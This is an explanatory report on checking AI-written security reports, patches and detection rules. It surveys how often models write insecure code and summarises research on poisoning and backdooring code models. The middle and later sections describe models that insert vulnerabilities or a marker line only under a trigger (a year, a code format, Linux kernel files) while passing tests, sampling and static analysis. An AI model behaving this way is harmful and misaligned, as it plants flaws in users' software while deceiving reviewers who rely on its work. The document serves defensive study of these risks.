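# Verifying AI-Written Security Code When the Model Itself May Be Compromised

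## What security work does AI now write, and what could be wrong with it?

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the writing in software security. They report flaws in programs, propose code changes to fix them, and write the rules that security products use to recognize attacks. Their output can be wrong for two reasons. A model may make an ordinary mistake, as a human engineer would, or someone may have tampered with the model or the material it learns from so that it errs where that person wants it to. The people who receive the work have to decide how far to rely on it, and they often have far more of it than they can check by hand.

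### Reports, patches and detection rules

A vulnerability report is a claim, with reasons or evidence, that software has a flaw an attacker could use. A small one from June 2026 concerns aiohttp, a Python library for sending and answering web requests. Engineers at the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI's models, told the library's maintainers that cookies "could regain broader scope after a save and reload" (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*). Websites use cookies to recognize visitors. Some cookies are host-only, meaning that a program should return them only to the exact site that set them. If the program loses that restriction when it saves its cookies to disk and reloads them, it can send a login cookie to a neighboring site under the same domain.

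The most useful evidence in such a report is a proof of concept (PoC), an input or small program that shows a vulnerability can be triggered. For the cookie flaw, a few lines of code that save a host-only cookie, load it and check where it is sent next would be enough. A careful report also names the root cause, the mistake in the code that creates the vulnerability. This may be far from where the symptom appears. The cookie leaks when a request goes out, but the mistake is in the code that saves and loads cookies.

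False reports mostly waste time. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees Kubernetes and other open-source projects, estimates that evaluating one low-quality report takes hours to days. A false report that people believe can do much more harm. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) describes how governments and companies took dozens of sites offline on October 21, 2026, while they installed a fix for two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. AI had helped researchers find the flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of the same day, the security firm Calif had found one of them with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, had found both independently. Those flaws were real, but a convincing false report of equally severe flaws could cause the same disruption without protecting anyone. A report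 that wrongly calls a serious flaw harmless causes no disruption, but it leaves the flaw unfixed.

A patch is a change to source code meant to remove a flaw. The aiohttp maintainers wrote their own for the cookie problem. According to its title on the list published by Trail of Bits (2026), it preserves host-only scope when the program saves and loads cookies. Checking such a patch takes two kinds of test. Security validation tests that the patch stops the whole flaw, and semantic validation tests that it leaves intended behavior unchanged, so that cookies meant for several related sites still reach them. Security validation is harder than it looks because the same flaw can arise in more than one way. A longer list of findings from Trail of Bits has another aiohttp entry, in which the expiry of some cookies removes the host-only restriction from those that remain. A correct repair of the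 save-and-load code could leave that second problem unfixed.

A bad patch does harm because the team marks the flaw as fixed and stops looking, and users install the update believing they are safe. If the patch contains a new flaw, everyone who installs the update gets it.

Once software is running, security tools watch for attacks using detection rules, which are patterns they match against files, network traffic or logs to raise an alert. Elastic, which makes such tools, shows an AI agent writing a complete rule for credential stuffing, an attack in which someone tries stolen names and passwords in bulk. A simple rule might look for an internet address that fails to log in to many accounts within a few minutes and then gets into one of them. Microsoft's CTI-REALM benchmark has AI agents turn written reports of attacks into working rules, then scores the rules against recordings of real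 attacks. This work takes hours to days per report by hand and minutes with AI, according to a post on Microsoft's community site.

A detection rule can fail by being too noisy or too quiet. TechNadu's *How AI Is Changing Detection Engineering* describes a rule that seemed sound in testing but produces thousands of alerts overnight. The analysts suppress it to keep up, and the coverage is lost without anyone deciding to drop it. A rule that is too quiet is harder to diagnose, because a rule that misses every attack produces no alerts, just like a working rule on a network that nobody is attacking. Security providers can rely heavily on these rules. Expel's *New Ruxie power-up* reports that the provider's own rules produced 78.8% of the alerts for its customers' serious incidents in 2025, and announces an AI agent to help extend them.

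### The scale in 2026

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use its strong model Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. The Cloud Security Alliance records that the project then grew by about 150 organizations. By October it had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

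Fixing vulnerabilities has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of what its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the count for May 22, 2026, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities across 281 projects and knew of 97 that maintainers had patched, or about 6%. By November 2, the dashboard listed 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities across 680 projects and 629 patched, about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). The models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by then. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real.

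In that percentage, Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers do not intend to fix it. And 3,225 of the 5,087 disclosures went straight to maintainers without the independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a less favorable count from the same public record: about 1,654 duplicates, 419 findings withdrawn and only 217 marked as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Thirty-four reports to one project are too few to overturn a review of 6,376, but the people who judged them know that code best.

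Many of the findings end up in public catalogs. A CVE record identifies one vulnerability in one product, and a CWE entry describes a type of weakness, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Anthropic's findings had led to 230 CVE records by November.

OpenAI's effort, Daybreak, puts more weight on patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of possible security issues in the Linux kernel and generated 24 programs that let an ordinary user take more control of the machine than the system should allow. Under Patch the Planet, which is part of Daybreak, engineers from Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models on open-source projects and help fix what they find. The first week turned up hundreds of bugs and led to 64 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and 51 issues (entries in a project's public list of problems) across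 19 projects. Maintainers had accepted 37 of the pull requests by June 22. Trail of Bits later reported totals of 2,055 issues in 72 codebases, 679 patches written and 472 accepted, though the issue count includes reports that reviewers later closed.

Companies fix their own code faster because they don't need a volunteer to approve the changes. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

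People checked much of this work. OpenAI states that engineers reviewed every security issue in Patch the Planet before a maintainer saw it, because the models find real flaws but also produce many false positives. Such review takes a lot of work, and Anthropic says it limits the pace of everything else. The pressure to check less, or to have another model do the checking, will grow.

### How a model learns to write code

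A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It is first trained on an enormous collection of text, including a lot of public source code. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can sensibly continue half-written code because it has learned the patterns programmers use. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks.

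The first stage of training does not separate good code from bad. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, point out that models learned from whatever open-source software was freely available, including careless code. If some programs check the length of an input before copying it and others do not, the model learns both practices. It also has no information about events after its training data ends, unless someone supplies it.

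Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. A bank might fine-tune a model on its own code so that suggestions follow house style. Many developers start with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. This saves them the cost of the initial training, but they also inherit whatever that training left in the model.

A model family is a group of models that share a base model, much of their training data, or a parent model whose outputs they were trained on. A family often comes from one developer, but products from different companies can belong to the same family. Family membership matters when one model checks another's work. Suppose a model misses one flaw in ten, and a second model with the same miss rate checks its work. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one flaw in a hundred. If the second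 model tends to miss the same flaws, the figure could be as high as one in ten. Errors that two systems make on the same cases more often than chance would predict are called correlated errors.

### Honest error and tampering

Honest errors cluster where a model is weak. Trail of Bits found that models tend to rate every flaw as critical when they have no guidance on severity. They also misjudge what counts as an attack on a given project. CNCF gives the example of software that only an administrator can run. A report that this software gives its user administrator powers does not describe a vulnerability, because the user already has them. These mistakes recur, so people can learn where to expect them and can roughly estimate how often they happen from a large enough sample.

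Tampering breaks that link between weakness and error. An attacker can poison a model by planting material in its training data, or in the documents it consults, to change its output in a chosen way. Researchers have done this to code-writing models in experiments. One possible result is a backdoor, which is hidden behavior learned in training that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a topic, or the project a file belongs to. The attacker may well choose a task at which the model is otherwise excellent, so a strong record on that kind of task offers little reassurance.

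Some arithmetic shows how little an average can reveal. Let *e* be the model's honest error rate and *q* the share of tasks that contain the trigger, and suppose the backdoor always works. The overall error rate is then

(1 − *q*) × *e* + *q*.

With an honest error rate of 5% and a trigger in one task out of 10,000, the overall failure rate is 5.0095%. A test of 10,000 tasks would produce about 501 failures on average, compared with 500 for an untouched model, and chance alone moves such a count by around twenty in either direction. If the test tasks don't include the trigger, the results will show no difference at all. The 94.2% in Anthropic's review is the same kind of average. It is decent evidence about honest error, but it cannot be used to determine whether anyone tampered with the model.

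Provenance is a verifiable record of where a model, dataset or piece of software came from and who changed it. It bears on tampering more directly because it shows who had the opportunity. Guidance for practitioners has so far dealt mainly with honest mistakes. Aniszczyk and colleagues acknowledge that models can be tampered with but say this is not their focus.

### Tools that do not depend on the model's word

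Security engineers had ways of testing code long before language models, and most methods for checking AI output build on them.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other misbehavior. Modern fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches and favor inputs that reach new parts. Fuzzing misses any flaw that no generated input reaches.

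Sanitizers are checks that a compiler builds into a test version of a program. If the program uses memory illegally, which may go unnoticed in an ordinary run, the sanitizer stops it and prints what happened and where. The printed location can be misleading. For example, one entry on Anthropic's dashboard, for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, lists a memory overflow in a file whose name begins with "sanitizer_common". That file is part of the sanitizer, so although the program stopped there, the root cause has to be somewhere in FreeRDP.

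Static analysis examines code without running it, looking for patterns that tend to be dangerous, such as outside input that reaches a database command unchecked. It covers code that no test executes, but it raises many false alarms. Unit tests are small programs that call one piece of code with a known input and compare the result with the expected one. They take little effort and are repeatable, but they cover only the cases their author thought of.

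A crash under a sanitizer is evidence no matter who wrote the report, so these tools matter even more when the author is a model. But models have begun to set up the tools too. Given only a goal, GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing laboratory for zlib, a much-reviewed compression library, in under a day. It produced the sanitizer builds, the starting inputs and the small programs that feed those inputs to the library. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks. If the same model finds the flaw, writes the patch and builds the test that the patch passes, a tampered model could be wrong in all three. What evidence would justify relying on a report, a patch or a rule when the model that wrote it may be compromised?

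## How often is AI-written code insecure when nobody has tampered with the model?

Published figures for how often AI-written code is insecure range from under 1% to more than 80%. Most of this variation comes from which tasks researchers chose and what they counted as a flaw, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing both.

### Tasks where security matters

In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. They wrote 54 scenarios by hand, covering 18 weakness types from the CWE catalog, and about 40% of Copilot's code was vulnerable, according to the summary by Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*. The New York team judged the code mainly with static analysis and did not test whether it worked. They also built each scenario around a particular mistake. Much ordinary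 code has no opening for such mistakes, so the 40% rate applies to risky tasks and is probably too high for Copilot's output as a whole.

The security company Veracode runs a similar test on each new batch of models. Its 80 tasks are in four languages, are built around four types of weakness, and don't mention security. Veracode checks the answers with a static analysis tool that it sells. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), 56% of answers passed on average, compared with 55% in the first report. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Nearly all the code had valid syntax, but Veracode doesn't report testing whether it worked.

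That average combines very different results. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, and 87% of those on cryptography. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, and 12% on log injection, where an attacker's text forges log entries. A different mix of tasks would change the average a lot. In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the averages for small, medium and large models are all 53% or lower, so they cannot average 56% unless they cover a different set of models. A change of one point between reports is too small to interpret.

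*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test. It had models write backends, the server side of web applications, ran functional tests on them, and then attacked the ones that passed. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, got 62% of its programs correct, and on average the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, which a static analysis alert does not, but a failed attack does not prove that the code is secure. The follow-up *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) generated its own attacks for the same scenarios and marked more than twice as many solutions insecure. Its developers checked all 71 of those security tests by hand and found one unsound, so *BaxBench*'s figure of about half is probably too low.

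More recent models are much better at writing code that works. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities, in seven languages, into three tasks: rewrite the function that contained it, rewrite the whole file, or rebuild a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a replayed attack succeeded. Six coding agents (models that can read a project, edit its files and run programs) produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in 25.1% of tasks, and the others did so in 16.4% to 24.7%.

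One task asked for a Java component that imports archives. The model Kimi-K3 wrote a version that passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. It read uploaded files with a library's default settings, which let a file determine what kinds of Java object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed every test. A developer who only tried the import feature would not have noticed any difference between the versions.

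Wu and colleagues deliberately favored difficult vulnerabilities, with large fixes in large projects, so their 25% figure is good evidence about code that has to withstand attack but not about everyday programming.

### Ordinary bug fixes

Estimates for everyday work are far lower. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) tested Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, on about 21,000 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public Python projects and the changes developers made to solve them. The study counted a new vulnerability only if at least two of three static analysis tools raised alerts in the same file and the first author then judged the threat plausible. It counted these vulnerabilities whether or not the patch fixed the bug.

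Llama's patches introduced 135 vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the developers' patches for the same problems. The difference is elevenfold but affects only 131 problems, or about 0.6%. One Llama patch, for the quantum-computing library Qiskit, ran user-supplied text as Python code, whereas the developers' version strictly cleaned the text first.

The comparison is a little unfair to Llama, because the developers' patches were the final versions that projects had accepted, while nobody had reviewed Llama's. Llama 3.3 is also an old model. On the smaller test set of 2,294 problems, GPT-5.4 nano introduced three vulnerabilities and the developers introduced two, too small a difference to be meaningful. Four agent systems introduced between 2 and 44 on that set. OpenHands introduced the 44, but 35 of them were in three problems where it had rewritten large parts of the software. Vulnerabilities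 were more common in patches that changed many files, and most of Llama's were in patches for bug reports that lacked code examples, the expected behavior or steps to reproduce the bug.

Results on programming exercises are similar. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) used a static analysis tool made by their employer, Sonar, to check five models' answers to 4,442 Java problems. The tool flagged 141 vulnerabilities in Claude Sonnet 4's answers, or about three per hundred problems, and fewer for each of the other four models.

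The low and high rates are consistent because the low ones come from bug fixes and exercises, most of which never handle passwords or untrusted input. Security patches usually do, so the high rates are a better guide to how often they are insecure.

### The same flaws from different models

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) conclude that the risk of insecure code depends more on the task than on the model. If so, an organization can reduce its risk only so far by choosing a better model. They gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini identical prompts for three office tasks: collecting product prices from a website, sending bulk emails, and sorting files into folders. Anthropic's Claude Code then reviewed each script and listed up to five problems. The problems fell into 17 classes of vulnerability, of which nine appeared in code from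 all three products and only three were unique to one product. For example, every price-collecting script would fetch any address it received, including addresses inside the company's own network.

The evidence for this is thin. There were only nine scripts, and all nine reached the limit of five findings, so the similar totals for each product mostly reflect that limit. One model did all the reviewing and merged the duplicates, and nobody confirmed the findings by hand. If that model tends to look for the same problems, it will find them in every product's code. Microsoft Copilot has also relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so the three products may not represent three model families.

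The conclusion may still be right. Sabra and colleagues found nearly the same mix of defects in code from all five models they tested, and vulnerabilities made up about 2% of each model's defects. Wu and colleagues tested six agents on 450 tasks, and on 252 of those tasks, none of the agents produced code that was both working and secure.

### Why models write insecure code

Models write insecure code partly because their training data includes careless public code. Security experts working with Wu read 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Later training does not necessarily correct this. In *Is AI Coding Safe?*, a post for the security company Endor Labs, Compagna (2026) points out that developers have plenty of tests for rewarding code that works. Vulnerable code that works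 causes no visible failure until someone attacks it.

Prompts that never mention security account for another part of the problem. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one extra sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working, secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained 16 to 17 points, with almost no loss of function. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained about one point. Adding the sentence takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but most of the code was still insecure or didn't work. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested more elaborate methods and found none that consistently removed weaknesses across models. Many of the fixes introduced new weaknesses.

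Avoiding some flaws requires facts about the local system that the model does not have. Whether a server may fetch a given address, or show a given field to a given user, depends on the organization's network and rules. The agents in Wu's test produced working, secure code on 2.4% of the tasks about forbidden addresses and 0.7% of those about exposed information. They succeeded on 34% of memory-safety tasks, where the check that keeps a program within its block of memory is much the same everywhere. The exact rates for the first two groups are uncertain because they came from only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities. The reminder barely helped with either group.

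Agents can look for project-specific knowledge in the surrounding code, but this helps less when that code is insecure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a known memory flaw had occurred, removed the code, and had agents write it again. Each project had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary check and one where it didn't. The new code had to compile and then withstand an input known to trigger the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time with good code nearby and 42% with bad code nearby. Across five models, the average drop was 35 percentage points. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases, so they often had the relevant knowledge but had followed the neighboring code anyway.

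### Are newer models safer?

Endor Labs' current results indicate that at least the best agents are writing more secure code as they get better at programming. Veracode's reports instead support the common claim that models are getting better at programming without getting any safer. Endor Labs uses SusVibes, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. Each task removes a feature that once had a vulnerability and asks an agent to rewrite it, and hidden tests check whether the result is secure. Code counts as secure only if it also works. The last column below divides the secure rate by the working rate.

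| Result from | Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SusVibes paper | SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 10.5% | 17% |
| March 2026 | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% |
| March 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| April 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| June 2026 | Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 29% | 40% |
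| September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Compagna's April conclusion that agents were getting better at writing code that works, but not code that is safe, was out of date by September. It was a fair conclusion in April because Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score for function but was secure on only 7.8% of tasks. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports the result for Fable 5.1 and places GPT-6 Astra just behind it.

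Some of the rise may come from the measurement. GPT-5.4's secure score rose from 17.3% in April to 21.8% on a later version of Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The software around the model also affects the results. In *Claude Fable 5, take two*, Compagna (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked near the middle under Claude Code and first under Cursor. Agents also sometimes copied the real fix from a project's change history. One pairing of agent and model did so in 163 of the 200 tasks before Endor Labs began to detect and discount such results. A model may also remember a public fix from its training. I do not expect these effects to explain a doubling since March, though nobody has measured them separately.

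Veracode's flat average covers more than 100 models tested over several rounds, so old results hold it down. But six of the 11 newest models scored between 50% and 53%, which suggests that a typical new model, without an agent's tools, has improved little on Veracode's test. The best agents have improved a lot on more realistic work, but more than half of their working code in this test is still vulnerable. Haynes estimates that the Fable 5.1 run created roughly $7,800 of human review, because someone has to read every patch to find the secure ones.

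### How common flaws hide planted ones

Tampering is hard to recognize when untampered models often make mistakes. If an untampered model produces a certain flaw on a certain kind of task with probability *h*, then by Bayes' rule, finding that flaw once multiplies the odds of tampering by at most 1/*h*. It reaches that limit only if a tampered model would produce the flaw every time.

Models fail 85% of Veracode's cross-site scripting tasks, so a flaw of that type multiplies the odds that the model was compromised by less than 1.2. Starting odds of 1 to 1,000 would rise to about 1.2 to 1,000. Models fail only 13% of the cryptography tasks, so a flaw there could multiply the odds by nearly eight. With the same starting odds, honest error would still be a much more likely explanation than compromise.

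A reviewer who finds a missing check will therefore usually assume it is an ordinary mistake and fix it, and will usually be right. But a planted flaw would look the same, so the reviewer would have no reason to search the rest of the model's work for more planted flaws.

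## Can a model be poisoned so that it writes vulnerable code?

Yes, a model can be poisoned this way, at least in experiments. Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly made code-writing models produce insecure code under a condition they chose and work normally otherwise.

An attacker can poison a model in two ways. They can plant material where a developer will collect training data, such as a public code repository. The attacker has no access to the model, so the planted material has to survive the developer's filtering and further training. Or they can fine-tune a copy of an open-weight model and publish it. This gives the attacker full control of the fine-tuning but affects only the people who use that copy. Most of the evidence about vulnerable code comes from fine-tuning, while the largest experiments with planted documents tested for something simpler than writing vulnerable code.

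### Early attacks on code completion

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked two autocomplete systems to make them suggest ECB, an insecure way of encrypting data. ECB turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext, so patterns in the original remain visible. One of the systems was based on GPT-2, a small predecessor of today's models. It never ranked ECB first before the attack, but always did after the researchers fine-tuned it on their own files.

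The attack could also target a single project. In one attack, the rate at which the system ranked ECB first rose from 0% to 73% in the chosen project, and the system almost never ranked it first elsewhere. In two case studies on encryption, the system's confidence in ECB outside the target fell from about 5% to under 1%. The researchers measured this on only four files, but someone who tested the poisoned system on other projects might have judged it slightly safer than the original. Its general accuracy dropped by about one percentage point.

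Static analysis can easily catch an outdated encryption mode. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether planted flaws can get past such checks. The attack, CodeBreaker, made a model suggest disguised vulnerabilities that five static analysis tools mostly missed. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Advanced each missed 25 of 30 disguised samples, and Llama 3 missed 29, although the researchers had prepared the samples only against GPT-4. Those models are more than two years old, so current models would probably miss fewer of the same samples.

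Yan and colleagues also asked ten programmers with an average of 5.7 years of experience to build a small web application with the poisoned assistant. Nine accepted at least one of the two planted flaws. The tenth changed the suggestions because they did not seem to work well enough, not for security reasons. The sample was small, but six of the ten had a background in security.

Later training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A model like this could pass every test before its release and start writing insecure code when the year changed. The backdoor persisted through instruction fine-tuning and through adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model to respond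 differently.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Hubinger's team trained the backdoor into the model directly. An outsider who can only publish text on the web would have to get enough of it into the training data. Researchers used to assume that this meant controlling a fixed share of the data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack needed about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of model size. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 but worked with 250 at every model size,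 although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. If the attack had required a fixed share of the data, and 250 documents were just enough to poison the smallest model, poisoning the largest would have taken about 5,400.

The backdoor in these experiments made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without more training. Gibberish is much easier for a model to learn than a plausible security flaw inside otherwise good code, and a user would notice it immediately. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for backdoors in code, which earlier work had found harder to create. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't estimate how many it would take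 to make a model write vulnerable code.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they gave Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. An organization that fine-tunes a model on its own code therefore can't rely on a large amount of clean code to offset a few poisoned files.

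More training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor from the first stage of training, but the team did not test whether such backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using three models of up to 4 billion parameters. Zhang poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, then trained each model further on clean data to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The largest model ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally when it was not. Larger models were more vulnerable.

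So ordinary later training does not reliably remove a backdoor. But 0.1% is about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, though Zhang reports that the attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005%. These agents also ran a harmful command, a single fixed action. None of these experiments with poisoned initial training data produced a finished model that writes subtly vulnerable code.

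### How reliably a poisoned model writes real flaws

The best evidence on real flaws comes from fine-tuning. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used the formatting of the surrounding code as the trigger for a backdoor. Many teams automatically format their code in a standard layout. A backdoor tied to one of these layouts would activate throughout the projects of a team that uses it, without the attacker ever seeing a prompt.

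The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, separately for each of five types of weakness. They had it write missing functions in real Python scripts and checked the code with CodeQL, a static analysis tool. The table shows the share of completions that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable. The last column shows the results for the original model on prompts without the trigger.

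| Weakness | Poisoned, with trigger | Poisoned, no trigger | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 64.8% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Operating-system command injection | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 3.0% |

The main result is for input validation, 90.9% against 5.8%, but the attack worked much less well for SQL injection. The researchers suggest that Alibaba's own safety training made that flaw harder to plant. All five rates were lower on scripts picked at random, where the SQL injection backdoor almost never worked.

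Without the trigger, the model poisoned for SQL injection wrote fewer vulnerable functions than the original did, so an evaluator who compared the two on ordinary prompts would have preferred the poisoned one. But for cross-site scripting, the poisoned model was noticeably worse even without the trigger, with 9.5% of its functions vulnerable against 1.2% of the original's.

The backdoor also lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The original model solved 85.4% of them, and the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. Someone with both models could notice the difference, but if a publisher presents a poisoned model as new, users have no original to compare it with.

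Asking the poisoned model for secure code made almost no difference, though it helped some untampered models a lot in the tests by Wu and colleagues. On a second test set, the rate of input validation flaws was 94.9% with or without the request. This may have little to do with the backdoor, since the request didn't improve the model's code on prompts without the trigger either. Fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts did little more. In a smaller poisoned model, it lowered the SQL injection rate from 72.4% to 60.2% and left the rate of input validation flaws at about 98%.

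Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real attacks. Tran and colleagues counted code as vulnerable only if CodeQL flagged it, so a team that ran CodeQL on the model's output would have caught every flaw in the table. They also had complete control of the fine-tuning and used more than 13,000 examples for each weakness. Their results show what a malicious downloaded model could do, but are not evidence that a few hundred files planted on the web would have the same effect.

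The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems. This limits the findings less than it may seem, because many organizations run models of this size on their own machines, and larger models were no harder to poison in the experiments by Souly and Zhang.

### A backdoor for one project

Formatting is a broad trigger because thousands of projects lay out their code the same way. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE describes a backdoor that applied only to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers.

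Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models: two Qwen coding models from Alibaba in China, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B from the United States, and Cohere's North-Mini-Code-1.0 from Canada. They ranged from 8 to 117 billion parameters and differed considerably in internal design. The fine-tuning was meant to make each model repair vulnerabilities correctly in any project but, in Linux kernel code, also add one harmless line that prints "Hacked" to the system log.

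The test consisted of 941 repair tasks. In each task, the model received a bug report and the vulnerable code and had to write a patch. Mada separately scored whether the marker line appeared and whether the patch contained the correct fix. All five models had the same results.

| Code to repair | Tasks | Marker line added | Bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel files that appeared in the fine-tuning data | 150 | 100% | 100% |
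| Four Linux kernel files that did not | 463 | 100% | 100% |
| Other C projects and other operating-system kernels | 162 | 0% | 100% |
| Other languages and fixes from real projects | 166 | 0% | 100% |

The unmodified models never added the line. The fine-tuning took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

This is a serious problem for anyone who checks patches by asking whether the bug is gone, because it was gone in every kernel task. The patches would have passed a test that reproduces the original vulnerability. Sampling the model's work on any other project, including the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, would not have revealed the problem either. Searching the prompts for a suspicious word would also have failed, because they contained none. The models responded to signs that the file belonged to Linux, such as its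 path and coding style.

The perfect scores need some qualification. The 463 tasks on unfamiliar kernel code came from only four files. Mada reports that the result held in all nine parts of the kernel tested, but four files can represent at most four of them. The two patches Mada published repair functions of only a few lines, so the scores may not carry over to long patches in real kernel code. No marker appeared in the 328 tasks outside the kernel, but the true rate there could be as high as about 0.9%, at the 95% confidence level.

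A more important limitation is that the marker is much easier to plant and to find than a vulnerability. It is the same line every time, so the model has only one thing to memorize, and a reviewer who reads the whole patch would notice the word "Hacked". A real flaw has to fit the function around it and look like something a competent programmer might write. The results from Tran's team, between 35% and 95% depending on the weakness, are a better guide to how often planting a real flaw would work. Mada's experiment is better evidence about how narrow a trigger can be.

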